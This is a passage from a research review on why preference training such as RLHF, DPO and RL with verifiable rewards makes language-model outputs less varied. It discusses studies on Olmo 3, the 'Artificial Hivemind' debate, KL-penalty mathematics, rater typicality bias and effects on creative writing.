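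Across all tasks, the effective number of distinct answers fell from about 3.4 to 1.8, while the variety of wording stayed the same or rose. Word counts would therefore not have shown most of the narrowing, and checking only for repeated phrases could make the trained models seem more varied than the base model.

### Lost errors and lost alternatives

On the six tasks with automatic checks, Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of the loss of variety was narrowing among correct answers. The share was 83% for instructions with checkable constraints, such as a required format, and 57% to 64% for mathematics. On two sets of programming problems, it was 38% for MBPP and under 10% for HumanEval. The rest came from the disappearance of wrong answers.

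These shares are rough estimates. Dividing the average losses in the paper's appendix gives more than 60% for MBPP instead of 38%. The HumanEval estimate is based on few solved problems, because the base model solved only about 23 of the 164, even with 16 attempts at each. Correct MBPP programs also became more alike in structure, with the average distance between them falling from 0.93 in the base model to 0.59 in Think and 0.69 in Instruct.

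Stories show the conflict between quality and variety most clearly. Embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20 in both the Think and Instruct lines, and the Vendi score fell from 6.9 to 2.6. Yet GPT-4.1-mini, used as a judge, preferred the final models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. It compared one story with another, so it could not penalise a model for writing much the same story 16 times. The judges in OpenAI's 2020 summarisation study had the same limitation.

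Some of the variety in the base model's stories may have come from incoherent writing, which the researchers had no automatic way to exclude. But incoherence is unlikely to explain all of such a large drop. An agency or publisher that samples many drafts from a model trained this way should expect better but more similar drafts.

### Reinforcement learning without the earlier stages

The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity, so reinforcement learning does not always narrow outputs much. But they also improved much less than Instruct and Think. They solved 50% to 61% of the school mathematics problems on the first attempt, while the base model solved 56%, Instruct 80% and Think 93%. The judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time, which is unsurprising because their training did not reward good stories.

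The loss of diversity seemed to depend on the type of reward. The model rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity on average, while the one rewarded for working code kept 88%. The model rewarded for mathematics fell in between. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that more specific rewards leave fewer acceptable answers.

The study's own results support this only weakly. The 99% average depends heavily on one test of code reasoning, on which diversity roughly doubled. A second code model, trained for more steps, should have narrowed further, but its embedding distance on general instructions was 0.31, compared with 0.18 for the first. The study therefore gives a law firm little reason to expect a broad rubric to preserve more variety than a strict check.

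The researchers also stopped the Think models from writing out their reasoning, to test whether that format was limiting the diversity of the answers. They concluded that it was not, because diversity stayed low on most tasks while accuracy fell. Summaries were an exception, as the final Think model's embedding distance roughly doubled on two of the three summary tasks, from 0.16 to 0.32 and from 0.09 to 0.22. But the summaries also became much worse, so a user would have gained little from the extra variety.

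### How far the Olmo 3 results apply

All 13 models had 7 billion parameters and came from one family, so larger models may behave differently. Karouzos and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 0.6, which favours likely words more than the base model's recommended setting of 1.0. They tested 1.0 only on the base model, whose average embedding distance was 11% lower at 0.6. That drop is far smaller than the losses from training, but a higher temperature could affect the trained models differently.

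The biggest gap for organisations that use expert preferences is that reinforcement learning in this study relied on verifiable rewards, not on a reward model trained on preference pairs. DPO was the only stage that used preferences, and GPT models judged some of its preference pairs. The experiment by Kirk and colleagues included a learned reward model, but it did not follow a modern recipe through each stage. Nobody in either study trained a model on the choices of lawyers, doctors or copywriters.

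### Do different models give the same answers?

Different models may give similar answers, so an agency that finds one model repetitive might not get more variety by switching to another. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests from real users to more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25. Each model answered every request 50 times. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

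Some answers matched word for word. When Jiang and colleagues asked for a description of slim iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models gave an identical motto for a page about success and wealth. The 50 most similar answers to each request came from about eight different models on average.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these figures lack a fair baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is 0.1 to 0.2. Any two sensible answers to the same request will be more alike than that. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* accepts that answers to unrelated requests are not a matched baseline.

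Schaeffer and colleagues instead measured the similarity between answers that addressed the same request but expressed different ideas. They told the ideas apart either by having a language model label them or by grouping the embeddings. The median similarity was 0.70 with labelling and 0.72 with grouping.

| Pairs of answers to the same request | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
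| All pairs, as reported by Jiang and colleagues | 81% | 61% |
| Different ideas, according to a language model | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, according to embeddings | 61% | 32% |

Jiang and colleagues' figures in this table come from a sampling method meant to increase variety, and ordinary sampling gave figures at least as high. A similarity above 0.7 is poor evidence that two answers share an idea. But pairs with a similarity above 0.8 were two to three times as common among all answers as among answers with different ideas, so some of the repetition was real.

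The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is the request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues reported that the answers formed two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 2,150 of the original answers, 90% mentioned a river and only 3% mentioned weaving. The two-group description was therefore wrong, and the answers were even more repetitive than it implied. Time was also one of the least varied of 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried with newer models, so it is not a typical case.

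People might also compare time to a river, since the metaphor is one of the oldest. Without human answers to the same requests, nobody can say whether the models are narrower than the people they might replace. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect such answers from crowd workers but suspected that language models had written most of them. *Artificial Hivemind* also does not show that preference training caused the similarity, because it did not compare models before and after each stage of training. Jiang and colleagues leave open whether the cause is shared training text, later training or something else.

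The study also tested how well automatic scores match people's opinions of open-ended answers, using 25 human ratings for each item. Reward models and LLM judges agreed less with the average human rating when answers were similarly good or when people disagreed about them.

### Does training lose solutions that the base model could find?

Researchers who test models on mathematics and code usually ask whether a trained model can still solve everything its base model could. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models solved more problems when both had many attempts.

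Yue and colleagues also found that the base models could already produce the trained models' solutions. They concluded that reinforcement learning had made solutions the base models could already produce more likely, had added no new ones, and had made some rare but correct solutions harder to find. But training a model to imitate a stronger model's answers could teach it new ways of reasoning.

Scores based on many attempts can be misleading, because a model can reach a correct final answer by luck. If the answer is a whole number from 1 to 1,000, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 random guesses will be correct. A base model that spreads its guesses widely could therefore score well without working out the answer.

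The Olmo 3 results, which count a question as solved if at least one of 16 attempts is correct, are mixed. On school mathematics, the base model solved 95% of problems, and the RL-Zero models solved between 94% and 97%. On questions designed to invite common misconceptions, the base model solved 29%, against 19% for Think and 20% for Instruct. On HumanEval, the code model trained for more steps solved 90% of problems, against 14% for the base model. The base model's score is so low that the trained model may mainly have learned to present code in the expected form. Yue and colleagues also used many more than 16 attempts, so these results don't settle the dispute.

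*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model if developers choose a suitable sequence of problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) treats the loss of variety as a result of training for too long. If either is right, the pattern that Yue and colleagues found depends on how developers train the model and is not a fixed limit of reinforcement learning.

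Comparing several attempts at a problem also helps less when a model's answers vary less. When Karouzos and colleagues took the most common of 16 answers to each school mathematics problem, the base model's accuracy rose from 56% to 80%, while Think's rose only from 93.0% to 93.4%. Think had less room to improve, but its answers were also so alike that a second attempt rarely corrected the first. A tax firm that checks a calculation by having a model repeat it could therefore get the same wrong answer each time and accept it.

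### Thomson's reward@k test

Thomson Reuters checked for narrowing because reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the policy gives, so a model that lost its best answers during DPO would be a poor starting point. Chen and colleagues calculated reward@k before and after the two DPO stages, for k from 1 to 8, on prompts that the model had not seen in training. The prompts covered summaries, experts' everyday requests, citations in research reports and questions about the model's own identity.

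After DPO, reward@k was higher for every value of k in all four groups, and it kept rising as k increased. Chen and colleagues concluded that DPO had not collapsed the model onto a narrow set of responses. The test supports only the more limited conclusion that the best score from up to eight attempts had gone up.

A rising reward@k curve shows only that rewards vary. The best score in a sample cannot fall when another answer is added, and on average it rises whenever some answers score higher than others. For example, eight summaries could make the same points in the same order, with one scoring lower because it has a wrong date. Reward@k would still rise with k, even though the other seven summaries were almost identical.

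Noise in the judge can have the same effect. If a judge's scores for one unchanged answer vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of eight scores will be about 0.07 above the average, so reward@k would rise even if the model gave the same answer every time. The curve can also be flat when the answers vary, for example if a model offers eight different legal arguments and the judge gives each of them 0.9.

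Every good answer to a question about the model's identity should give the same name, so a curve that rises with k mostly reflects the model sometimes getting its name wrong. But a lawyer who asks for a legal argument may want several good answers that take different approaches.

The test also came before reinforcement learning, so it did not measure how varied the finished model's answers are. Thomson Reuters could measure this by having the finished model and the original Qwen model each answer the same requests several times, discarding answers below a set standard and asking lawyers to group the rest by the argument they make. If the original model's answers fell into more groups, training would have narrowed the advice.

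## Why preference training narrows outputs

Researchers have offered four main explanations for narrowing. The training objective may favour a few answers even when many are good. Raters may prefer familiar text. Using a single score may override minority preferences. The example answers used before any reward is applied may also be too alike. Several of these causes could operate at once, but they have different implications for specialised models.

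### An objective that favours few answers

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, asked how varied a policy would be if training worked perfectly. They started from the closed-form solution for the best policy. Dividing the formula for answer A by the formula for answer B removes the unknown Z(x), and taking logarithms gives:

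log [π\*(A) / π\*(B)] = log [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] + (r_A − r_B) / β

How often the trained model gives one answer relative to another depends on how common each was in the reference model and on the gap between their rewards divided by β.

A small β turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability. If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, a β of 0.001 makes the higher-reward answer e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, times as likely as the other. GX-Chen and colleagues describe that value of β as commonly used.

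When two answers have equal rewards, the last term is zero whatever the value of β, so the policy keeps the reference model's ratio between them. Shifting probability from the common answer to the rare one adds no reward, and the KL term penalises any change in their ratio. Suppose a reference model solves a problem by a standard method 60% of the time, by an unusual but valid method 4% of the time, and wrongly 36% of the time. If every correct answer earns the same reward and training removes all the wrong ones, the two methods end up at about 94% and 6%, with the standard method still 15 times as common.

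This result explains why training fails to even out the proportions of different correct answers. Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo 3's correct answers became more alike after training. The result does not explain that finding, because perfect training would leave the relative proportions of equally rewarded answers unchanged.

If the better answer is also the rarer one, a stronger penalty does not always preserve variety. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example with rewards of 1 and 0.75, in which the worse answer starts out about 6.7 times as likely. If these were the only two answers, the best policy would divide its probability as follows:

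| β | Better but rarer answer | Worse but commoner answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.13 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 96% | 4% |
| 0.01 | Almost 100% | Almost 0% |

The β that makes two good answers equally likely differs from pair to pair, so a prompt with many good answers may have no single β that keeps them all likely.

Some researchers instead blame the form of the penalty. The usual version averages over the policy's own answers, and Karouzos and colleagues call it "mode-seeking by construction". GX-Chen and colleagues disagree, showing that mode-seeking appears when a model is too simple to fit a target with several peaks, and that a flexible model can fit them all. They blame the target, and think that averaging over the reference model's answers instead would not reliably prevent the narrowing.

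### What happens on the way to the best policy

GX-Chen and colleagues tested the equal-reward case by asking a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to pick 1 or 2 at random. Either number earned a reward of 1 if the format was correct. They trained the model several times with different values of β. In all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers, usually 1, which it had favoured from the start.

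That is more narrowing than their formula predicts. With equal rewards, the best policy would have kept the model's original balance, so a run that settled on the less likely number moved in a direction the formula rules out. The training process itself must have added to the narrowing.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) argue in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* that outputs narrow because a policy learns only from the answers it gives, so it gets more practice at the common ones. In their simplified model, the push on each answer equals its probability times its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose a policy gives one correct answer 60% of the time, another 20% of the time and wrong answers the rest. If correct answers have a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the average reward is 0.8, so both correct answers have an advantage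 of 0.2. But the push is 0.12 for the first and only 0.04 for the second, so the first answer's lead grows. Chance can also put the rarer answer ahead early in training, and the same feedback then favours it.

Sinha and colleagues call the resulting collapse inevitable, which is too strong. As wrong answers disappear, the advantages of the correct ones shrink towards zero and the drift slows. Their equation also omits the KL penalty, which pulls the policy back towards the reference model's balance, so their argument applies best to the many recent methods that drop the penalty. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* had already argued that reinforcement learning on reward alone leads to this kind of collapse.

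Sinha and colleagues tested their explanation on a grid with four equally good regions. GRPO settled mostly on one region, even with an entropy bonus. When they divided each reward by how often the outcome appeared, the policy covered all four, and its distance from the ideal distribution fell by 89%. In a four-dimensional version with 16 good regions, the distance fell by only 29%. The feedback therefore seems real, but correcting it solved only part of the problem.

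Evidence from realistic language tasks is weaker. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a small Qwen chat model on ordinary user requests with a learned reward model, which is close to what an organisation would do. GRPO changed the average number of distinct answers to a set of creative prompts from 4.01 to 3.96, well within the margin of error. Diversity of meaning fell by 12%, while diversity of wording rose. Earlier training may already have narrowed this model. But the RL-Zero versions of Olmo 3, which started from a base model and had no KL penalty, also kept most of their diversity. The objective may explain the end point of training, but actual runs can stop long before reaching it.

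### Raters who prefer familiar text

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the narrowing to the preference data. People tend to like what is familiar and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. If raters have these habits when comparing answers, they will favour typical answers over unusual ones of equal quality. Even a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would learn the same bias.

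The argument uses an answer's probability under the reference model as a measure of how typical it is. The reward is then:

r = true quality + α × log π_ref

Here α is the strength of the typicality bias. Putting this reward into the closed-form solution multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(α log π_ref / β), which equals π_ref raised to the power α/β. The best policy is therefore proportional to:

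π_ref^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β)

Any positive α makes the exponent greater than one, which shifts probability from rare answers to common ones. Suppose three equally good slogans have reference probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If α is 0.3 and β is 0.1, the exponent is 4.

| | Slogan 1 | Slogan 2 | Slogan 3 | Effective number of slogans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
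| Raised to the fourth power | 0.0625 | 0.0081 | 0.0016 | |
| Divided by the total | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 1.6 |

The last column uses the same formula as the Vendi score. Without typicality bias, the best policy would have kept all three slogans at their original probabilities. The bias can therefore explain why good answers become less varied than they were in the reference model, which the equal-reward result does not explain.

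*Verbalized Sampling* measures the bias with HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness, raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 when typicality was measured with the Llama 3.1 405B base model and 0.65 with the GLM 4.5 base model. An answer's chance of being rated more helpful was 17 to 19 percentage points higher when it was one standard deviation more typical than its rival than when it was one standard deviation less typical.

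However, a clear, well-organised answer may be both more probable and more helpful than a muddled one with the same facts, so some of the measured α could reflect a reasonable preference for clarity.

In a second check, Zhang and colleagues took 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets and counted how often five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability. The rates ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%, against 50% for guessing. They were lowest for OpenAI's summarisation data, which people had labelled, and several points higher for a dataset labelled by GPT-4. This suggests that replacing people with an LLM judge would not remove the bias towards probable answers. However, this check has the same weakness as the first, because better answers may also be more probable.

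The estimates of α also cannot be used directly in the formula. *Verbalized Sampling* estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is the sum over its tokens. For a 100-token answer, an α of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to 0.0057 on the sum. With a β of 0.1, the exponent is then about 1.06, compared with 6.7 for a one-token answer.

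An exponent of 1.06 would have little effect. Raising probabilities to a power resembles lowering the sampling temperature, and a temperature of 0.6 corresponds roughly to an exponent of 1.7. That temperature reduced the Olmo 3 base model's diversity by only 11%, far less than training did. Typicality bias of the measured size could therefore considerably narrow names, headlines and slogans, but it seems too weak to explain most of the narrowing in long answers unless β is very small. With a β of 0.001, the exponent for a 100-token answer would again be 6.7.

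The experiments in *Verbalized Sampling* changed the prompts given to trained models, not the preference data used to train them. They therefore do not show how much variety a model would keep if its raters had no typicality bias. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same answers, correcting the labels for typicality for only one copy.

### One score for many people

Even unbiased raters may want different things, and a conventional reward model gives each answer only one score. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, argue that this makes the model favour the majority. When developers pool comparisons from several groups, the reward model learns an average weighted by how many labels each group supplied. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the model's error for a group has a lower bound that rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive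 and its share of the labels shrinks.

Suppose 80% of the labels come from lawyers who choose a cautious clause over a commercial one nine times out of ten, and 20% from lawyers who choose the commercial clause equally often. The cautious clause wins 74% of the pooled comparisons, so its score is higher by log(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05. If the two clauses start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the best policy writes the cautious clause about 35,000 times as often. Pooling the labels weakens the minority's effect on the scores, and optimising for those scores then almost eliminates the commercial clause from the output.

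Chakraborty and colleagues tested the effect on film reviews with two constructed groups. The majority wanted positive text of any length, while the minority wanted short text of any sentiment. The trained model wrote very positive text but did not keep it short, even though short, positive reviews would have satisfied both groups.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, reply that better reward models would not be enough. They define preference collapse as an extreme case in which minority preferences have almost no effect on the policy, and show that it can happen even when the reward model captures everyone's preferences exactly. If 51% of people prefer one of two answers and training maximises reward with no penalty, the policy will always give that answer. If the two answers start out equally likely, the policy will give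 the preferred one 60% of the time with a penalty weight (β) of 0.1, and 98% of the time with a β of 0.01.

Setting β to 1 makes the policy match people's preferences only if the reference model gives every answer the same probability. Suppose the reference model gives answer A 99 times as often as answer B, but 80% of people prefer B. Training with a β of 1 raises B's share only from 1% to about 4%. An imbalance in the reference model can therefore outweigh the preference of a large majority. Xiao and colleagues show that replacing KL divergence with other common measures does not remove the problem, which supports GX-Chen and colleagues' view that changing the form of the penalty is not enough.

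Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from Llama 2 7B and OPT-1.3B to see how often reference models are so lopsided. In most pairs, the reference model gave one answer nearly all the probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. But the researchers suggest that differences in length may be responsible, since every extra token lowers a text's probability. The probability of one exact wording is also a poor guide to the probability of a view. A model may almost never write a particular 200-word defence of the commercial clause but still defend it often in other words.

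Xiao and colleagues analyse the same solution as GX-Chen and colleagues but disagree with them about what a good policy would do. Xiao and colleagues think an answer that 60% of people prefer should appear 60% of the time, whereas GX-Chen and colleagues want all answers above a quality threshold to be about equally likely. An organisation that complains of narrowing should decide which it wants, because a policy that matches its experts' votes would still rarely give an answer that few of them favour.

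Aggregating people's preferences cannot explain all narrowing. Olmo 3's correct solutions to school arithmetic problems became more alike, even though mathematicians agree on the final answers to such problems. Aggregation best explains narrowing where people hold competing views, as when physicians choose between two reasonable treatments.

### Narrow examples before any reward

A model can lose variety during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), before preference training begins. If its SFT examples come from one or two sources, it learns the limited range of answers those sources give. In Olmo 3, the largest loss came when the Think model imitated answers from two other models.

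Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO then removed little more variety because the chosen and rejected answers were both close to the model's existing outputs. They conclude that training data affect when and how sharply a model loses variety, but not how much remains at the end, because the Think and Instruct lines ended with similar diversity. The comparison cannot establish this, since Instruct started from the already narrowed Think model. A model trained on varied examples from the beginning might have kept more variety.

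Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) also ran an experiment that is closer to specialisation because it moved models from one kind of text to another. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, they used human preferences about summaries of Reddit posts to train base models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, then tested them on news articles. For some models, they created new preference pairs for the news articles. A larger teacher model wrote every chosen summary, and the rejected one was always the article's original summary.

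Training on the teacher's answers improved quality but reduced variety. When the 8-billion-parameter Llama model was fine-tuned with SFT on Reddit summaries alone, an LLM judge preferred its news summaries to the original ones 36% of the time. Training on the original news summaries raised this to 55%, and training on the teacher's summaries raised it to 83%. Methods that relied on the teacher's answers also caused mode collapse. How the researchers adapted the models to news often mattered more than which preference method they used.

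This is good evidence that a single source of model-written answers can narrow a model while it adapts to a new field, but not that the narrower subject was responsible. The preference pairs also rewarded the teacher's style directly, so the experiment does not cleanly separate the effect of the examples from that of the preferences. An organisation that has few expert labels and asks one strong model to write all its chosen answers would face both effects.

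### What the explanations predict for specialised models

None of these experiments varied the number of experts who supplied preferences or compared a house style with a general one, so the predictions in this table are inferences from the explanations.

| Feature of a specialised project | Should it increase narrowing? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Small expert pool | Probably | The pool may lack some legitimate views |
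| Strict house style | Yes in form, less clearly in ideas | The examples and preferences share one style |
| One business outcome | Only if it separates good answers finely | Small score gaps matter when β is low |
| Chosen answers from one model | Yes | The model learns that source's limited range |
| Narrow subject matter | Not by itself | A narrow subject can still have many good answers |

A small panel can miss a minority view. If one lawyer in five favours an approach, a randomly chosen panel of three has a 51% chance of including nobody who favours it, while a panel of ten has an 11% chance. A small panel is also more likely to be unanimous, which leads the reward model to score two defensible answers further apart. The policy would then favour one of them more strongly than a broader panel's votes would justify.

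Aggregation is less of a problem, however, for a firm whose experts share one view and supply all the labels, because there is no minority among them whose preferences would be lost in the score. The model may then reflect the experts' preferences better than a general model does, but still leave out approaches that are common elsewhere in the profession.

The effect of a house style depends on which model measures typicality. A plain, unusual style may score as untypical under a general base model, so experts who prefer it could at first counteract the bias towards familiar text. If the firm then fine-tunes on its own documents and uses the result as the reference model, the house style becomes the typical one, and any remaining bias would reinforce it. *Verbalized Sampling* did not measure α separately for specialists, so their bias could be stronger or weaker than other people's. At the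 same α and β, the bias should harm short advertising slogans more than long legal memos.

Many different outputs can satisfy a single business outcome. If a software test accepts every working program, the best policy keeps the relative probabilities that the reference model gave those programs. The feedback that Sinha and colleagues describe could still narrow the range of programs during training. Click-through rate gives almost every advertisement a different score, so with a small β an advertiser could lose good alternatives because of commercially unimportant differences or errors in the reward model.

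The objective has no term for how specialised a field is, so specialisation should cause extra narrowing only where it changes the rewards, the reference model or β. Narrowing within each organisation also does not necessarily make the whole profession's output more uniform. If two law firms train on different experts' choices, each firm's model could become more predictable, yet the two models could differ more from each other than if both firms had used the same general model.

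## What narrowing does to creative work

Researchers usually call a piece of work creative if it is both new and good, or at least suited to its purpose. By that definition, neither a slogan of random words nor a copy of last year's best slogan is creative. Narrowing mainly threatens newness, and readers can see the damage only by comparing many pieces.

### One good answer and many similar ones

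Psychologists' standard tests of creativity score one person's answers at a time. In the Alternate Uses Task, people think of unusual uses for a common object such as a shoe. In the Divergent Association Task, they list words as unrelated to one another as possible. Language models do about as well as people on such tests. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) describes one study in which models did better and a larger one, with 9,198 people, in which people did slightly better. But in another study, the word "ocean" appeared in more than 90% of the models' lists. Scoring each list separately doesn't reveal this repetition, because "ocean" is a good answer.

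Stories show the same pattern. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI to write a story, with no further instructions. Of the 20,000 stories, 51% mentioned a lighthouse, and 88% contained at least one of 11 words, including the names Elias, Mara and Elara. "Elias" appeared about 900 times as often as in a collection of published novels. Someone who read only one of these stories would not notice the repetition.

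Hamilton and Mimno searched Olmo 3's public training data for the source. Only about 4% of the stories used after the base-model stage contained any of the 11 words, although the share rose from 3.0% in the SFT data to 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. They suspect that training steers models away from the copyrighted characters and adult content in many of the other stories, but they did not retrain a model to test this. Typicality bias doesn't obviously explain the pattern, since these words are rare in ordinary text. If a few thousand stories can have this much influence, a catchphrase in a small share of an agency's chosen advertisements might also spread to much of its model's output.

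Switching to another company's model may add less variety than it once did. Patel and colleagues compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, pairing each model only with those from other companies. On the Alternate Uses Task, the average embedding distance between answers fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. On the 100 open-ended requests from *Artificial Hivemind*, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Some of this change could come from models adopting similar layouts, and the study does not show whether preference training caused it.

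### An early comparison from marketing

*Creativity Has Left the Chat* (Mohammadi, 2024) compared the base version of Llama 2 7B with the chat version, which Meta had trained with RLHF. Each model invented 100 customers and wrote their reviews of a coffee machine that connects to a smartwatch.

| | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Ages | Under 10 to nearly 70 | 28 to 35 |
| Nationalities | Many | 3 |
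| Personality types, out of 16 | 16 | 6 |
| Gender | About 80% male | Almost all female |
| Reviews | Negative to very positive | Almost all very positive |

In a second experiment, each model completed the phrase "Grace Hopper was" 200 times. The chat model's descriptions of the computer scientist fell into four distinct groups and had an average similarity of 0.35, compared with 0.16 for the base model's. When Mohammadi changed "was" to "was not" in one description, the chat model returned to one of its usual descriptions. A third experiment measured the entropy of the five most likely next tokens, which has a maximum of 2.32 bits. It averaged 1.48 bits for the base model and 0.96 for the chat model.

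Mohammadi defines creativity as variety alone, which would make random text highly creative, so the experiments show a loss of variety but not necessarily a loss of creativity. The chat model had also gone through SFT, so the comparison cannot show how much of the loss came from RLHF. The base model's customers did not resemble a realistic market, since there were four men for every woman. Still, a company that tested an advertisement on the chat model's customers would get responses mostly from enthusiastic women in their early thirties.

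### The structure of stories

A repetitive plot or a uniform tone is harder for an editor to fix than a character's name. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for such patterns in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. They cut off human-written stories partway through and had versions of the model from each stage of training write the rest. The table compares these continuations with the original endings of 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*.

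| | Human authors | Base model | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic changes | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.081 |
| Sentences expressing conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Sentences expressing surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral sentences | 29% | 13% | 45% |
| Variation in style between stories (human = 1) | 1 | 6.0 | 0.5 |

Unevenness measures how much the size of the change from one sentence to the next varies. It is high when a story stays on one subject for a while and then changes abruptly. The final model wrote at a steadier pace, with less conflict and in a more uniform style. When the model continued the same story five times, DPO caused much of the narrowing. The variation in style among the five continuations was 83% of the base model's after SFT, but only about 40% after DPO.

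The base model is not an ideal to return to, since its endings were too emotional and its style varied six times as much as the human authors' did. Li and colleagues reject the idea that training simply does what a good editor does, partly because they say the final model ended up further from human levels of emotion than the base model had been. Their own figures do not support that. The gap from the human level shrank from 27 percentage points to about 12 for conflict and from 12 to 8 for surprise and curiosity, and it stayed at about 16 for neutral sentences. Their better argument is that training moved the model's style further away from the *New Yorker* stories, which professional editors had worked on. But nobody asked readers whether the endings felt flat.

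A general model may also suit a literary magazine worse than a website for amateur stories, because the magazine would lose more of what makes its fiction distinctive. In the study, conflict, surprise and curiosity made up 41% of the sentences in the *New Yorker* endings, compared with 23% to 27% in two collections of non-professional fiction. When the final model wrote the endings, the three collections differed by only about three percentage points.

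Training designed to preserve variety may not keep stories varied in their emotional arcs (how the mood changes from beginning to end) or types of opening. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a paper from a workshop at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, found that both narrowed even with such training. One method of this kind, from *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (2025), changes DPO so that the model learns more from good answers that differ from the others for the same prompt.

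The workshop paper points out that developers usually judge these methods by differences in wording or embeddings. Ten stories about different people in different places would score well on these measures even if all ten opened with a description of the weather and ended in reconciliation. The paper's preliminary explanation is that preference data contain unintended signals, which training exploits and amplifies. If raters slightly favour hopeful endings, for example, a policy could learn to give nearly every story one. This would be a form of over-optimisation, and rewarding more varied wording would not correct it.

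### Whose taste the reward model learns

Li and colleagues suggest that reward models trained on broad preferences may suppress literary styles that most raters do not choose. They propose separate reward models for different kinds of writing, or preference pairs that include unusual literary work, but have not tested either idea. A publisher could apply the first by training a reward model only on its own editors' choices.

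Experts and lay readers seem to judge fiction differently. Patel and colleagues cite a study in which models' short stories scored lower than human ones for novelty and surprise in expert and automated evaluations, whereas lay raters often find AI-written stories more creative. A reward model trained on lay choices could therefore reward qualities that professional writers consider ordinary.

A reward model that matched expert writers more closely would solve only part of the problem, because it would still score one text at a time. If an editor prefers a lighthouse story to an alternative, a perfectly accurate reward model will score it higher, however many lighthouse stories it has already scored. Benchmarks have the same limitation. Patel and colleagues note that tests of creative writing such as LitBench mostly check whether outputs meet a recognised standard, not how they relate to one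 another.

Training on expert edits could remove habits that editors dislike, but it need not make stories more varied. Suppose an editor replaces the name "Elias" in every draft, usually with "Tom". The resulting preference pairs teach the model to avoid "Elias", but it may learn to overuse "Tom" instead. Edits are also less likely to change a plot than a phrase. A publisher that trains on edits should therefore compare the names, openings and endings in a large batch of stories before and after training.

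### When people write with AI

People can reject or rewrite a model's suggestions, so a narrow model need not lead to narrow work. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, tested this with 38 experienced writers, who produced 300 short essays on 10 topics. Each writer worked under three conditions: alone, with the base model GPT-3, and with InstructGPT. The models wrote about a third of the text in the essays they helped with.

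The average overlap between the main points of essays on the same topic was 0.154 for people working alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Only InstructGPT made a statistically significant difference. The text that people wrote themselves became no more alike, so the extra similarity came mainly from the model's contributions. The experiment is useful because it separates the effect of AI help in general from the effect of a model trained on human feedback. But the increase was only about 8%, and InstructGPT had also gone through supervised fine-tuning.

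Users may be unable to see this narrowing in their own work. *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation* (Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, 2024) compared ChatGPT with Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with prompts for creative thinking, in a study with 36 participants. Each person's ideas were about as varied with either tool, but different people's ideas were more alike with ChatGPT. *Creativity beyond the isolated mind* describes a similar finding by Doshi and Hauser (2024) in story writing. Access to AI improved the ratings of individual stories, particularly those by less creative writers, but made the stories more similar.

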